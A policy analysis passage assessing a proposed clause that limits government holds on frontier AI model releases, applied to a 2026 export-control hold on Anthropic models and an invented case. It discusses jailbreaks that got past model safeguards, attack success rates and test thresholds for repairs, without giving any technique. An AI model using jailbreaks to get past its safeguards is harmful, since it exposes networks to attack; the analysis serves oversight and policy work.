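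The initial 30-day period follows the rules for drug trials and mergers, and the court's role also comes from merger review. In July 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. The 90-day limit on a hold is shorter than that gap, so it should normally end before open-weight models catch up and the hold loses its purpose. These numbers are choices, and someone who expected reviews to be harder could defend 45 days instead of 30.

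### Test 1: the hold on Fable 5

The order reached Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Under the clause, Commerce would have had to give the company written reasons by 15 June and make a public announcement by 19 June. The hold would have ended by 12 July unless a senior official had extended it.

The hold ended on 30 June, so the deadline would have changed nothing. The written reasons would have mattered more, because Commerce would have had to name a specific weakness and a test. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted that Anthropic, in its statement of 12 June, said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on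 latest AI models*. Recklessness may be a good reason for officials to distrust a company, but the company can't fix it by adding a classifier.

With hindsight, it is easy to write a test for the jailbreak that requires the safeguards to block the reported technique in, say, 99% of attempts. Anthropic's new classifier did better than that. CAISI tested it, but because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, the clause would have required another tester, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to confirm the result. The hold might have ended a few days earlier, depending on when the classifier was ready.

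The fear of foreign military use is much harder to turn into a test. Commerce could have asked for checks on users' identity or location, and Anthropic could have appealed if it thought they were impossible. If Commerce could not think of any test, it would have had no exit condition to offer, and the appeal body could have ended the hold for that reason. A danger can be real even if nobody knows how to measure its end, so some officials would see this as a serious defect. But that kind of danger calls for a lasting restriction, which a court should examine, rather than a review.

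The clause would also have affected the bargaining. Most of what Anthropic promised the government in June was unrelated to the reported jailbreak, so Commerce could not have made it a condition for ending the hold, though Anthropic could still have offered it. Christopher Padilla, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, said on LinkedIn that the administration's AI policy showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. The clause would remove one opportunity for such transactions, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill would probably keep making promises.

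The effect that the rule on narrow holds would have had is less clear. Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to a weaker model and kept Fable 5 available for everything else. But it would have needed a classifier to recognise those requests, and the reported technique got past the safeguards. Officials could reasonably have refused to rely on those safeguards until Anthropic had repaired them. The clause requires a narrower hold only "if the developer can separate" the dangerous ability, and the two sides would have argued about whether Anthropic could.

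### Test 2: a severe weakness on day 30

In this invented case, a developer submits a model that can break into well-defended networks. Its safeguards normally prevent this, but the reviewers find a universal jailbreak.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer provides the model and all required documents |
| 6 | The jailbreak produces a working attack in 60 of 200 attempts |
| 9 | The agency sends written reasons and sets the test: no working attack in 3,000 attempts with the jailbreak and close variants of it |
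| 22 | The developer installs a first repair |
| 28 | The jailbreak, slightly reworded, still works in 16 of 200 attempts |
| 30 | A senior official extends the hold to day 60, but lets vetted security companies use the model |
| 51 | After a second repair, outside testers make 3,000 attempts and none succeeds, so the hold ends |

The clause gives a sensible result here. The developer cannot release a dangerous model merely because 30 days have passed, and the agency cannot extend the hold without a new test. If the reviewers had found nothing by day 30, or had not started, the developer could have released the model.

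If testers make *n* independent attempts in the final test and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. That limit is 0.1% after 3,000 attempts. After only 100 attempts it is 3%, which is far too high for this model. Even at 0.1%, a persistent attacker could eventually succeed, so the developer would still need to watch for repeated attempts. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which makes their attempts less independent and the estimate too optimistic.

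Suppose instead that the second repair also failed. The official could extend the hold once more, to day 90, and the agency would then have to go to court. A judge who saw that the jailbreak still worked would probably grant the extra six months. The model would then be under an access restriction, with a public decision and a set date for the next decision. If the judge refused, the developer could legally release a model with a known severe weakness. The developer might still hold it back for good commercial and legal reasons, but would not be legally required to under the clause.

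### What the clause leaves to judgement

Someone still has to decide how serious a problem must be to justify an extension, and which test to use. A severity scale for jailbreaks would help with the first decision, but officials could disagree about the score. If the test is badly chosen, a dangerous model can pass or a safe one can fail. The appeal body needs enough technical knowledge to notice either mistake.

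A shortage of staff would be a more ordinary problem. The clause releases a model if reviewers do not finish in time, which protects developers from neglect but could expose the public to an untested model. Congress could reduce this risk by paying for enough reviewers. It would also have to decide what happens during a government shutdown. CFIUS stops its clock during one. Under the same rule, the 2025 closures would have more than doubled the maximum length of a 90-day hold if they had all fallen within it. It would be better to keep a few AI reviewers at work, as the government already does with other staff who protect life and property.

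The ban on using another law to impose a second hold is hard to enforce, because an agency can describe an old finding in new words. A court could compare the evidence behind the two holds, but the second might be over by the time the court ruled. The Center for American Progress recommends putting the same limits in every law that allows a hold, which would make the ban stronger.

Release by default is harder to defend for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. For these models, the default on day 30 could be a continued hold, as long as the agency had to go to court within a few days to justify it. The agency would then still bear some of the consequences of failing to respond, and a missed deadline would not make a dangerous model permanently available to everyone.
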